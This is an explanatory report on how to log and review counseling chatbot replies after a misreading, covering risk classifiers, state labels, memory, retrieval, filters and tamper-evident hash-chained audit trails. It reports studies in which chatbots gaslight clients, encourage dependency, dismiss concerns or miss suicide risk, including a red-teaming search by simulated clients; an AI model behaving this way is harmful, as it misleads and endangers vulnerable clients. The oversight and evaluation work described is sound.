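# Audit trails and therapist dashboards for reviewing counseling chatbots after a misinterpretation

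## How does a counseling chatbot choose its reply, and where can it misread the client?

A counseling chatbot is software meant to support a person's mental health through written or spoken conversation. The client is the person who talks to it, whether or not a therapist also treats them. Most counseling chatbots check for signs of danger, respond to what the client says, and offer coping techniques, which are exercises to reduce distress. Examples include slow breathing, grounding (turning attention to the immediate surroundings), and thought records, in which the client writes down a distressing thought and checks it against the evidence.

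A counseling chatbot sometimes misreads what a client feels, means, needs or risks. It may treat exhaustion as sadness, or a figure of speech as a threat. A therapist who learns of a misreading will want to know exactly what the client wrote, how the system interpreted it, whether an earlier session influenced the reply, and why the chatbot chose a particular exercise. If there was danger, the therapist will also want to know whether the system detected it and alerted anyone.

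To learn how a chatbot chose its reply and where it may have misread the client, the therapist needs an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of events and decisions kept in a form that exposes later alteration. A dashboard is the screen that presents this record to the clinician. A review means going back through a conversation to establish what happened, why, and what should change. All of this depends on which parts of the chatbot record what they did, because some leave no record.

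### Scripts and language models

According to Boit and Patil's *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, early versions of the chatbots Woebot and Wysa relied mostly on prewritten conversations and decision trees. The client's answer selected a branch, which determined the next reply. These programs could assign homework from cognitive behavioral therapy, but they adapted poorly to individual clients and often gave everyone the same generic encouragement. They also misread clients, usually because a client's words led to the wrong branch or didn't fit any branch. When that happens, a reviewer can trace the path through the tree to see why the chatbot replied as it did.

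A generative chatbot runs on a large language model. The developer gives the model a prompt, which can include instructions, recent messages and notes from earlier sessions. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete. Most systems pick with some randomness, so the same message can get a different reply the second time. The model version, instructions, randomness setting, filters, memory and retrieved material make up the configuration, and a change in any of them can change what the client reads.

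Most generative counseling chatbots combine a language model with other components. Suppose a client writes, "Two people from my group stopped talking when I came in. I can't do this anymore." In a typical system, that message passes through the steps below, though some systems order them differently or merge several.

| Step | Where it happens | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classifier | Separate program | A score or category for the message |
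| State estimate | Separate program in some systems, inside the language model in others | A written label, or nothing |
| Memory of earlier sessions | Separate store | The stored facts it supplied |
| Retrieval of exercises | Separate search | The search and its results |
| Generation of the reply | Inside the language model | The prompt and the reply, with no record of the interpretation between them |
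| Output filter | Separate program | The draft, the change and the rule behind it |
| Escalation | Separate program or a person | An alert, its recipient and its time |

### The risk classifier

The client's second sentence could be about the group or about staying alive. A risk classifier is a program that scores messages for danger, and systems differ considerably in how they respond to a high score. In a design that Boit and Patil published in 2025 but had not yet tested, a score above the threshold sends the client straight to an emergency response, and the language model never receives the message. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes Anian, a prototype for support around childbirth. Anian combines evidence from text and voice, keeps whichever signal indicates the higher risk, and blocks the ordinary generated reply when the risk is moderate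 or high.

Other systems let the language model answer. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested Sword Health's safety layer on synthetic conversations. Its classifier passes messages that may signal risk to a second model, which screens out metaphor, exaggeration and reflections on the past. If the risk still looks real, the layer adds a safety protocol to the prompt, and the language model writes its reply under that protocol. Ash, a chatbot already in public use, runs its classifier alongside the conversation. According to *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), Ash shows the client a banner with crisis resources when risk is confirmed, while the conversational model composes its own reply. A client may therefore see a crisis banner next to a calm, suitable reply about something that happened years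 ago. A reviewer who did not know the design could easily mistake this for a malfunction.

Classifiers miss signs of risk when clients speak indirectly. One Ash client created a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors for the level of danger. When later messages used only the code, the classifier did not flag them, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. One of the other three involved an ambiguous "SH", a common abbreviation for self-harm, at the very end of a session. Four of the six researchers work for the company behind Ash, and the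 sample covers only users who had agreed to share their data.

The other weakness is late detection. Sword Health's layer caught 92 percent of the risky conversations but only 57 percent of the individual risky turns, a turn being one client message with its context. Of 264 risky conversations, it first detected danger on the same turn as the psychologists in 146, one turn later in 37, and two or more turns later in 55. Some of that delay reflects the psychologists' own disagreement about when risk began. When two or more of them found risk in the same conversation, they picked the same starting turn only 61 percent of the time. The delay still matters for a review because every reply before the flag went out without the safety protocol.

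### The state estimate

A state estimate is the system's judgment of the client's condition at one point in the conversation. It may be explicit, as a label in a database, or only implied by the reply. Boit and Patil point out that current language models can detect intent and mood without help, and they propose adding smaller classifiers. If a system leaves the estimate to the language model, a therapist reviewing the conversation can inspect only the reply.

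*CounselPlex* (Kim, Godiva and Ro, 2026) shows how a chatbot can explicitly estimate a client's underlying problem, and how that estimate fails. CounselPlex is a spoken chatbot that can listen and talk at once. After the client has been silent for half a second, the model checks whether the underlying problem has changed. If it has, the model writes a label of one to seven words, such as "job loss". The system inserts that label into the model's text stream when the client next speaks, and on later turns until a new label replaces it. A client with two serious problems therefore has only one active label, although the rest of the conversation stays in the model's context.

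GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and consistency with the history. CounselPlex averaged 3.15 on turns where the client had just introduced a problem and 2.80 on turns where an earlier problem was still active. The reference replies in the source datasets scored 3.26 in both situations. Moshi, an older speech model without labels, dropped from 2.90 to 2.26. The label seems to reduce the decline but not prevent it, at least on synthesized speech scored by another language model.

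Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged 92.5 percent of the 666 labels correct and about fifty wrong. Kim and colleagues trace one of the wrong labels through a conversation. The client wrote of trying to stay positive while having too many thoughts at once. CounselPlex labeled the problem "breakup" and suggested picturing a happy moment from the relationship. The client then explained that the thoughts had become chronic and hard to control, but the chatbot tied them to the relationship again. When the client mentioned already having a counselor, it asked whether they had tried talking to a therapist. The insertion step cannot correct a label, so the early error shaped the later replies.

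A correct label can also leave out too much detail. In a second case, CounselPlex kept "family conflict" active for sixteen turns while a client described a rift with a sister, how it had escalated, and what the sister had accused them of. The chatbot kept the topic but lost these details, and then asked whether the two had been arguing a lot.

A label in the log shows reviewers that the system produced it, but they need a test to find out whether it reached the model and influenced the reply. When the researchers let the model write labels but did not feed them back during listening, the average score fell from 2.69 to 2.33, below that of a comparison system with no labels.

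### Memory of earlier sessions

Many chatbots carry facts from one session to the next. Boit and Patil's design keeps a "user state database" with mood trends, recurring triggers, coping techniques the client has liked, and progress on exercises. Storing this summary instead of the verbatim conversation protects privacy, but a mistake in the summary can persist with no transcript to check it against.

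Accurate information about a user can also lead a model to misread emotions. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports how 15 language models did on a standard test of emotional understanding, which asks what the person in a short scene most likely feels. In one scene, Kevin receives an unexpected promotion, and the right answer is joy. The researchers removed nine items whose answer might reasonably depend on who is asking, then placed a profile of the user, unrelated to Kevin, in the model's memory. Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always downward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91 percent correct to 80 with the profile of a privileged user and to 77 with that of a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 85 to 65 and 62, while GPT-OSS 20B improved by about six points. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are dated.

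Fang and colleagues sorted the mistakes of the models that write out their reasoning into five classes. Applied to the client whose group fell silent, they would look something like this:

- Persona distraction: an irrelevant stored fact enters the reasoning. The client lost a job in spring, so the silence must have been about the job.
- Complexity overreach: the reasoning wanders through possibilities that contribute nothing to the answer.
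- Logic inconsistency: it jumps between conclusions with no connection between them.
- Context fabrication: it invents circumstances, for instance that the two people had quarreled with the client before.
- Priority misalignment: it dwells on a trivial detail and passes over the important one, here perhaps the words "I can't do this anymore".

Persona distraction accounted for 71 percent of DeepSeek-R1's classified errors with disadvantaged profiles and 93 percent with privileged ones. For Claude 3.7, well over half of the errors fit none of the five classes, so the scheme gives reviewers a useful but far from complete vocabulary. It also relies on the model's reasoning text, which may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that includes what actually produced the answer.

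A therapist wants the chatbot to know the client because background changes what an event means, but the researchers deliberately built a test where it should not. Their result shows that models can fail to ignore an irrelevant stored fact, not that memory makes counseling worse overall. Fetching only the facts that look relevant may not solve the problem. When the researchers supplied just the three profile sentences closest to each question, two of the three models still scored significantly better with privileged profiles.

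Earlier conversation can also make a model less accurate, even when it is unrelated to the current question. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each test question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69 to 44 percent. A therapist therefore cannot assume that the model handles messages late in a long counseling session as well as it handled the early ones.

### Retrieval of exercises

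Before the model writes a reply, many systems search a library of clinician-approved techniques and add the best matches to the prompt. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to base the reply on approved material so that the model does not have to improvise an exercise.

The search depends on how the system has classified the client's message. In Boit and Patil's design, negative self-talk triggers cognitive restructuring (examining and rewording a harmful thought), while a request for motivation triggers behavioral activation (planning small rewarding activities). If the system misreads "I can't do this anymore" as low motivation, the client receives an activity plan. The exercise is then wrong even though every component after the classifier worked correctly. Boit and Patil give no figures on how often such a rule selects the wrong exercise.

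Retrieval is still one of the easier steps to review, because a search has an input and a list of results. The therapist can see whether a better exercise was in the library but wasn't chosen, or whether the library never contained one.

### Generation of the reply

Everything gathered so far goes into the prompt, and the language model generates text from it. In this step the model interprets why the two people stopped talking, but that interpretation isn't recorded separately. A developer could save the enormous number of intermediate values from the computation, but they have no labels showing that the model interpreted the silence as rejection.

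In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 604 short episodes, collectively called MentalLoom, in which someone's behavior has several possible explanations. A simulated user describes each episode and asks for plausible explanations, then asks twice for a shorter interpretation, and finally asks for a clearer answer. The user adds no new facts between requests. The researchers tested eight models on every episode three times, once with no mention of mental health, once with a disclosure of depression, and once with a disclosure of social anxiety.

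The researchers scored how strongly each response endorsed a view of the user:

score = (1/N) × Σ (v × c)

Here N is the number of explanations counted. For each one, v is +1 if it is favorable to the user, −1 if unfavorable and 0 if neutral, and c is 1/3 if the model presents it as possible, 2/3 if as likely, and 1 if as highly certain. A response with one favorable explanation marked "possible" and one unfavorable explanation marked "highly certain" would score (1/3 − 1)/2, or about −33 percent. Across the eight models, the average score rose from 3.8 percent on the first turn to 17.7 percent on the last, and from 5.2 to 23.4 percent when the user disclosed social anxiety. The models became more reassuring and more certain about the event, although they had no new information about it.

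Part of this effect may come from the last question, which asks for a clearer answer. Fong and colleagues tested this by asking the models the same final question without the earlier turns. Answers that followed a dialogue were still firmer and more favorable to the user. Mentioning depression in the story also raised the initial share of negative explanations from 30 to 39 percent, although explanations about the user's own part became more favorable. The episodes are synthetic, a language model did the scoring, and the study did not measure the effect on real people. Still, the researchers note that people with depressive symptoms tend to go back over unresolved events, which makes the repeated questioning realistic for these clients. Because no episode has a correct answer, the models' fault is being too certain rather than choosing the wrong explanation.

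A chatbot may also fail to acknowledge a client's suicide risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per turn. The participants then annotated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open general-purpose model. On the first turn, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk in an estimated 85 percent of replies about past self-injury, but in only 27 percent of replies about past suicidal thoughts. As the disclosures accumulated, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite the client to keep talking. Such invitations appeared in 14 percent of replies overall, and by the seventh turn the estimated chance of one after a disclosure of self-injury was under 1 percent.

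Nearly every reply expressed empathy, so a warm tone is weak evidence that the model recognized the danger. The study covers only one model, which is not a counseling product, and five orderings of the seven risk factors. But it illustrates a problem for reviewers. When a reply passes over a disclosure, they cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the model misread the message or read it correctly and worded the reply poorly.

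### The output filter and escalation

A filter checks the model's draft for forbidden content or a harsh tone, and may send it back to the model for another attempt or replace it with a standard message. Boit and Patil's design records every such change. Suppose the draft sensibly asked the client what "I can't do this anymore" meant, and the filter replaced the question with a general paragraph on self-care. A therapist who saw only the final message would attribute the error to the language model rather than the filter.

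Escalation brings in help from outside the conversation by showing crisis resources or alerting a person. Areias and colleagues had psychologists rate responses to risk as proportionate, too weak, too strong, or absent. Switching on the safety layer raised the estimated chance of a proportionate response from 63 to 89 percent for GPT-5-chat and from 28 to 88 percent for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Instructions around the model therefore accounted for much of the difference between good and bad crisis responses. The psychologists agreed only moderately on these ratings (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so two competent reviewers may well disagree about whether a response was too weak.

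### Harm that builds over several turns

The account so far follows a single message, but some failures are hard to see in any one reply. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, used a language model to play clients and to search for conversations of up to ten turns in which a chatbot causes clinically significant harm. They looked for seven categories of harm:

- toxic language
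- false statements
- gaslighting, which undermines the client's trust in their own perceptions
- encouraging dependency
- blaming
- overpathologizing, or treating ordinary reactions as illness
- dismissing the client's concerns

They also distinguished four roles the chatbot can play: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler. The roles differ in whether the chatbot or the client started the harmful behavior and how directly the chatbot contributed to it.

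The search succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against each of the eight models. This is a worst-case figure, because the simulated client kept revising its approach until it found harm or ran out of attempts. It does not estimate how often ordinary clients encounter harm. Two other results matter more for review. When the researchers removed the multi-turn interaction, success against Gemini 2.5 fell from 98 to 16 percent. The models' scores for clinical comprehension stayed high throughout, averaging 0.96 out of 1. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models understood what the client meant but failed to challenge it or hold a boundary, so misunderstanding was not the main cause.

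In one example, a client says that a friend keeps canceling plans and seems not to value her time. The chatbot replies that she clearly cares about the friendship and suggests that her feelings may be a bit heightened. This might seem acceptable once, but repeated over a session, it teaches the client to distrust her own judgment. Human annotators agreed least on cases like this, where the chatbot acts as an enabler, so a reviewer who samples isolated replies will probably overlook them.

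*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports the same tendency in chats with simulated clients who had different conditions. Concerning behavior increased with the number of turns, most steeply for clients with mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed at low risk, some worsened gradually, some went wrong right after the first turn and did not improve, and some recovered. The reply that prompts a complaint may therefore come well after the conversation began to go wrong.

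### Three faults with different repairs

A client will usually report any of these failures as bad advice from the chatbot, but the repair needed depends on where the advice went wrong.

In the "breakup" conversation, the chatbot misread the client's state. A better exercise for breakups would not have helped a client with uncontrollable thoughts, so the state estimate needs fixing. Kim and colleagues suggest attaching a measure of confidence to the label and letting the system revise it. If a system has no explicit label, the developer would first have to create one or find another way to check the chatbot's reading against what the client says next.

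A chatbot can also read the client correctly and still choose an unsuitable technique. For example, a client might write that paying attention to her breath makes her panic worse. The system correctly identifies panic, but fetches a slow-breathing exercise because the library lists it under panic. Retraining the classifier would not fix this. The library entry needs a note on when the exercise is unsuitable, and the selection rule has to use it.

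A chatbot can also choose a suitable technique but use it at the wrong time or in the wrong way. One CounselPlex client, worn down by caring for elderly parents, imagined having some help and said there could finally be time for personal interests. The chatbot immediately asked the client to commit to a weekly schedule. Planning enjoyable time is a reasonable suggestion for an exhausted caregiver, but this client had only just voiced some hope, and the reply turned it into an assignment. The fix is an instruction about pacing, such as to reflect the feeling first and ask before proposing a plan.

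In that last case, CounselPlex recorded the right problem, "elderly parent caregiving burden", but missed the change of mood. A therapist who counts mood as part of the reading would instead classify this as a misreading and ask the developer to re-examine the state estimate. Reviewers should decide whether mood counts before they sort cases, because a label like CounselPlex's describes the client's problem but not their feelings.

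## What must the log record so that a reply can be reconstructed?

A saved transcript contains the client's messages and the replies that appeared on the screen. Suppose the client whose group fell silent received a short message about self-care, suggesting they plan something pleasant for the weekend. Several sequences of events could have produced this transcript. The risk classifier may have scored "I can't do this anymore" just below its threshold. The state estimate may have been "low motivation". A note from an earlier session may have led the model to suggest planning an activity. Or the model may have drafted a sensible question, which the output filter then replaced.

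Some systems routinely produce drafts that the client never sees. In *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), a second language model judges the latest reply against the whole conversation, then approves it or sends it back with advice on revising it. A transcript from such a system lacks the rejected drafts and the objections to them.

The same problem arises in clinical training, where an instructor who sees only a wrong diagnosis can't tell whether it came from too short an interview, a poorly chosen examination, incomplete notes or faulty reasoning. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a simulator for psychiatric training that stores each practice case in full, from the interview to the treatment plan.

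### The fields for one turn

The table lists what a log needs for a single turn. The entries are invented and continue the example.

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input to the model | Instructions, last 20 messages, one memory item, one exercise, in that order | What text did the model work from? |
| Model version | General name requested, May 12 version answered | Which model wrote the reply? |
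| Instructions in force | Set 14, live since June 1 | Had anyone changed the instructions recently? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 100 | How much could chance have affected the wording? |
| Classifier score and threshold | 0.41 against 0.50 | Did the classifier run, and how close was the message to a flag? |
| State estimate | "Low motivation", set two turns earlier | How did the system classify the client, and since when? |
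| Memory items used | "Lost job in spring", from session 3 | Did an old fact enter the prompt? |
| Retrieved passages | Activity planning 0.82, grounding 0.79 | Which exercises did the search find? |
| Draft before filtering | A question about what the client meant | What did the model write? |
| Filter's action | Replaced the draft under rule 7 | Did the filter change the reply, and why? |
| Message shown | Standard self-care message | What did the client read? |
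| Flags sent | To the clinic's review queue at 21:00, after a later check | Did the system ask for human attention? |
| Who saw them, and when | Duty clinician, 08:15 the next day | How long did the client wait for a person? |

The log should record the assembled input that the model received, not just its separate parts, because the program may have dropped older messages to fit a length limit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft set of common field names from an open-source project, requires messages to be listed in the order the application sent them. It also allows developers to shorten messages in the log. The log needs to mark any such cut, or a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the model never received the missing text.

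The log should also show what information never reached the chatbot. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, from the health-data standards organization HL7, recommends recording data sources when a reader needs to know what information an AI system had and what it lacked. For instance, a client's crisis plan might be in the clinic's files, where the chatbot can't access it.

The log needs separate fields for the model name the company requested and the version that answered. A company may request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4", and get an answer from a particular dated version, such as "gpt-4-0613" (both are OpenTelemetry's examples). If the log contains only the requested name, a reviewer can't see that the version changed between two sessions. The log may also name the wrong supplier, because several companies' models accept requests in the same format and automatic logging may not distinguish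 them.

The randomness setting is usually called temperature, and a seed is a number that sets the starting point for the random choices. According to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. A replay, running the system again on the logged input and configuration, can therefore produce a different reply.

With its default settings, OpenTelemetry records too little for a therapist to review a conversation. It logs the model's name and the length of its reply, but leaves out the instructions, the client's messages and the model's replies because they are sensitive and take up a lot of space. The temperature is only a recommended field, so it may be missing too.

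The log should also include results that led to no action. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for recording the actions of AI agents, calls for a record of every refusal, block, error and timeout. A trail of only successful actions can't prove that a safety check ever stopped anything. The same reasoning applies to a counseling chatbot's low risk scores. A logged score of 0.41 shows the therapist that the message came close to raising a flag. Without an entry, the therapist can't tell a low score from a crashed classifier.

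The exercises that the chatbot considered but did not choose can be as informative as the one it chose. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an AI agent that manages smartphone reminders for better sleep. Its log records each reminder the agent reviewed, the agent's decision and its stated reason. The evaluation was small, with one of the researchers running the system on their own data. The stated reasons also may not accurately explain the agent's decisions.

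*ClinGuard* (2026) goes further for medical decisions and records each piece of evidence with its strength, applicability and contraindications, and the version of every rule applied. For the client whose panic gets worse when she focuses on her breathing, such a record would show whether the library entry had no warning that day or had one that the selection rule didn't take into account.

### An audit trail that includes human decisions

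These fields show that instruction set 14 was live, but not who allowed it or on what conditions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions alongside technical events. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which model version was serving customers, with which instructions and settings, and who had approved the release. In many organizations, they would have to piece this together from engineering tools, configuration files and email.

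The design has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the software write an event when something relevant happens, such as a new model release, a change of settings or a blocked reply. People add three kinds of event themselves:

- An approval authorizes a step, such as releasing a model version to more users.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within a stated time or scope.
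- An attestation is a signed-off statement, for instance that an evaluation is complete.

Each of these names the person responsible, the reason, the systems it applies to and any restrictions.

The store layer adds every event to the end of a single record that nobody may edit. The use layer has tools that let an auditor check that the record is intact, filter it into a timeline for one model or deployment, compare two versions, and export part of it. The export can also be recorded as an event, so the trail shows who looked at the evidence.

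All events share a short list of fields, which Ojewale and colleagues call the core schema:

- an event identifier and a timestamp
- the system, the person or program that acted, and the type of event
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a free-form field for details
- the fingerprints of the previous event and this one, explained below
- an optional digital signature

Suppose the clinical lead approved instruction set 14 on May 30 for adults only, with a waiver postponing its test on clients with panic attacks until July. The company released it on June 1, and the misreading happened on June 3. A reviewer who filters the trail by deployment sees all of this in one sequence and can immediately ask whether the client was an adult and whether the postponed test would have caught the problem.

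Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source library to show that developers can add such a trail with little extra code. It is a proof of concept, and they leave the question of how auditors would use one in practice to later research. The part of the library that monitors a live service records fingerprints of each request and reply, the response time and, optionally, a short preview, which is far less than the table above requires. They aim to preserve enough of the configuration to understand the context, but not every minor setting. That may be enough for a bank that wants to know what was live last month, but explaining a particular sentence to a client requires the exact settings.

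### What counseling adds to the core schema

The core schema identifies models, datasets and deployments, whereas a therapist starts from a client and a particular message. The schema allows for extensions, called profiles, in which a sector can require extra fields or a fixed order of events, such as an approval before every release. A counseling profile would need at least these additions:

- A coded client identifier, a session identifier and a turn number. Several events can share the same second, and the turn number keeps them with the right message.
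- The state estimate, with the turn that produced it and the turn on which it first reached the model. In CounselPlex, for example, the two moments differ.
- For each memory item, a source link to the exact words behind it. A reviewer can then see whether the client said "I lost my job" or something the system shortened too freely.
- The exercises considered, any warnings attached to them, and whether the client tried the one offered.
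- Separate times for sending an alert, delivering it, opening it and acting on it. An alert that reached a phone at 14:03 and stayed unopened until 16:00 is a staffing problem, and a better classifier would not have helped.
- Corrections by clinicians, as new events. If a therapist changes "low motivation" to "hopelessness", the original label has to stay, because the chatbot replied on the basis of that one.

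### How a hash chain exposes changes

Therapists and clients need to trust that nobody has rewritten the log after a complaint. A hash function helps with this by turning any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, while a change of one character gives a completely different one. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256, whose fingerprints are usually written with 64 characters. They link the records as follows:

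fingerprint of record n = SHA-256(event n + fingerprint of record n − 1)

The first record has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place. Here is a chain of three records, with invented fingerprints of only four characters:

| Record | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, client's message received | GENESIS | a91f |
| 2 | 14:02:11, risk score 0.41, threshold 0.50, no flag | a91f | 3c07 |
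| 3 | 14:02:15, self-care message shown | 3c07 | e5d2 |

Suppose someone later changes the risk score in record 2 from 0.41 to 0.14, so that a near miss looks like a harmless message. The altered event gives a different fingerprint, say b840, which doesn't match the 3c07 stored in record 2. If the person also replaces that 3c07 with b840, the chain breaks at record 3, which still lists 3c07 as the previous fingerprint. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain.

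To check a log, the library recalculates every fingerprint from the beginning and reports the position of the first mismatch. A damaged file would also cause a mismatch, and a mismatch doesn't show who made the change or what the original entry was. The reviewer would need a backup copy to recover the original score.

### What a hash chain cannot detect

A hash chain protects an event only after the software has logged it. If a developer never connected the output filter to the log, every hash will still match, even though the filter's results are missing. A false entry will also pass the check if it was false when logged. Defining which events each turn must produce is a partial remedy. If every client message should lead to a classifier score, a filter result and either a reply or an error, a simple program can search for turns where one of these is missing.

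The company that runs the chatbot usually holds the whole chain, so it can also rebuild it to hide a change. After changing the risk score, its staff could recalculate the fingerprint of record 2, then record 3, and so on to the end. The method is public and takes little computing time, and the rebuilt chain would pass every check.

To prevent this, the company can regularly send the newest fingerprint to someone outside the company. If the clinic receives e5d2 at the end of the day, a chain rebuilt the following week will have a different fingerprint for the end of that day. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside timestamping or transparency services for this, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain, a ledger with copies on many computers. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, another draft standard, rely on outside registration so that nobody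 can later deny that a record existed. The fingerprint reveals nothing readable about the client. If the company sends fingerprints only once a day, staff could still rewrite that day's records before the evening.

Outside deposits also reveal whether someone has deleted records from the end of the log. Recalculating a plain chain doesn't detect this, although Ojewale and colleagues say that recalculation confirms that nobody has shortened the chain. If someone deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match. Only a person who already knows the fingerprint e5d2, or how many records there should be, will notice.

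### Keeping the client's words erasable

A log that resists deletion conflicts with a client's wish to have a conversation erased, and with any legal limit on how long a service may keep it. Developers can avoid the conflict by storing the text separately and adding only its fingerprint and location to the chain. They can then erase the text without changing the chain, so the chain still verifies.

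Ojewale and colleagues include the option of storing sensitive content outside the main log, with fingerprints and redacted summaries that point to more restricted logs. OpenTelemetry also recommends outside storage for live services that handle sensitive data, partly because the log and the outside store can have different access rules. An engineer can then investigate a slow response without reading about a client's self-harm.

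Erasing a message's text may not be enough if its fingerprint remains in the log. Many counseling messages are short and common, so anyone who holds the fingerprint of "I want to die" can calculate fingerprints for likely sentences until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each message before calculating the fingerprint, storing that value with the text, and erasing both together.

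Each prompt repeats earlier messages, so one sentence from the client may appear in the stored input of every later turn, which makes it harder to control. The log can instead store each message once and record each prompt as an ordered list of pieces, with a hash of the whole prompt to confirm that the pieces have been reassembled correctly. Memory summaries and state estimates need to be stored the same way, since even a label such as "breakup" is private information.

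Standards drafts offer other ways to remove private content. One presentation at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) proposes deleting a single entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace. IETF's *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026) combines a hash chain with "redaction receipts."

Erasure makes review harder. Ojewale and colleagues advise logging as little personal content as possible and preferring facts about an event to its raw text. In counseling, however, the raw text is the main evidence. A reviewer who finds a score of 0.41 and no message can confirm that the classifier ran, but can't judge whether the score was reasonable.

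### Records held by several organizations

In many services, no single organization holds the whole record. The app company usually has most of the fields for a turn because its software assembles the prompt and runs the classifier and filter. The model provider knows exactly which model version produced the reply and may apply its own safety filters. The clinic knows whether anyone opened the alert and what the therapist did next.

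Ojewale and colleagues describe the same split for an AI tool that drafts visit notes in a health system. The vendor's records cover the training data and pre-release tests, while the hospital's cover when each unit started using a version and whether clinicians had to check the drafts. Where a company won't share its log, the researchers suggest a signed pointer, which is a signed reference to one entry, published with a few harmless facts such as the model version. A clinic could then confirm that the provider holds an unchanged record of the reply, but would still need the provider's consent to read it. The clinic would do well to settle that access in the contract.

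The separate logs also need shared identifiers and matching clocks. If the app company passes its session and turn numbers along with each request and alert, a reviewer can match entries across the logs. If the clinic's clock runs two minutes slow, a clinician can appear to have opened an alert before the chatbot sent it.

These logs have no common format yet. In a 2026 presentation to the IETF, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele pointed out that each vendor records AI agents' conversations in its own way, and that the IETF had no standard for verifiable records across vendors. Their draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, defines a shared format for session information and messages.

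HL7's *AI Provenance* defines how to record the model, input and output when AI creates or changes an entry in a health record. It would suit a chatbot that writes session summaries into the client's chart, but it doesn't cover replies that never enter the chart.

### Technical standards for AI logs

The closest international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft standard has three kinds of trigger for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It also covers storage and access, and includes a sample data structure but does not require a particular one.

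Much of the required information in that summary concerns technical errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. A misreading rarely produces an error code, because the software is otherwise working normally. A service that logged only faults would miss most of what a therapist wants to review. However, the contents list in the draft, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) from the German standards institute DIN, also includes a user's request and its result among the events that trigger logging, which would cover every turn of a conversation.

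A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and connects it to the logging rules of the EU's AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that both standards were unfinished, with ISO/IEC 24970 in final draft and prEN 18229-1 at public comment. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the European Commission first formally recognized a standard for high-risk AI in October 2026, and that standard covers quality management rather than logging.

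The formats developers use day to day are also changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) notes that OpenTelemetry moved its AI field names into a separate project in June 2026, and that the project had made no official release by August 21. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists useful fields for retrieved documents, their relevance scores, and ratings of a reply. HL7's guide is at the trial stage, and HL7 has revised how the guide represents prompts since the ballot version. A service that adopts any of these formats now should also log the format's version, so that a reviewer can still interpret the fields in a few years.

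### Sequence and cause

Ojewale and colleagues note that even a complete log shows the order of events but doesn't show that one caused another. In their mortgage example, the bank no longer has to reconstruct versions and approvals from memory, but it still has to analyze the logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice.

A record of the prompt doesn't establish which part of it led to a particular reply. Suppose the log shows that the memory item "lost job in spring" was in the prompt, and the chatbot then told the client that the group's silence was probably about the job. The client may also have mentioned the job ten minutes earlier, in which case the model might have written the same sentence without the memory item. To find out, someone has to run the system again with that item removed.

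## How can a reviewer find out why the chatbot answered as it did?

A reviewer should first check whether they can find the cause in the log, because running the system again takes time, access to the configuration and usually help from the company behind the chatbot. The log can be enough when a classifier, a search or a filter caused the fault. If the language model itself caused the fault, the reviewer needs to run experiments, and the results of some are easy to misinterpret.

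### Outputs of the separate components

The message from the client whose group fell silent raised no immediate alert because its logged score of 0.41 was below the threshold of 0.50. A reviewer can be sure of this because the alert rule is ordinary software that compares two numbers and gives the same result for them every time. A reviewer can check a filter just as easily from its log entry.

A faulty search takes slightly more work to diagnose. If the program searched for "low motivation" and passed along only activity planning, the reviewer can repeat the search with "hopelessness" and see whether a better exercise comes up. The reviewer needs the exercise library as it was on the day of the original search, because a newer version may include exercises added since then. Ojewale and colleagues advise developers to keep versions of prompts, search indexes and safety policies.

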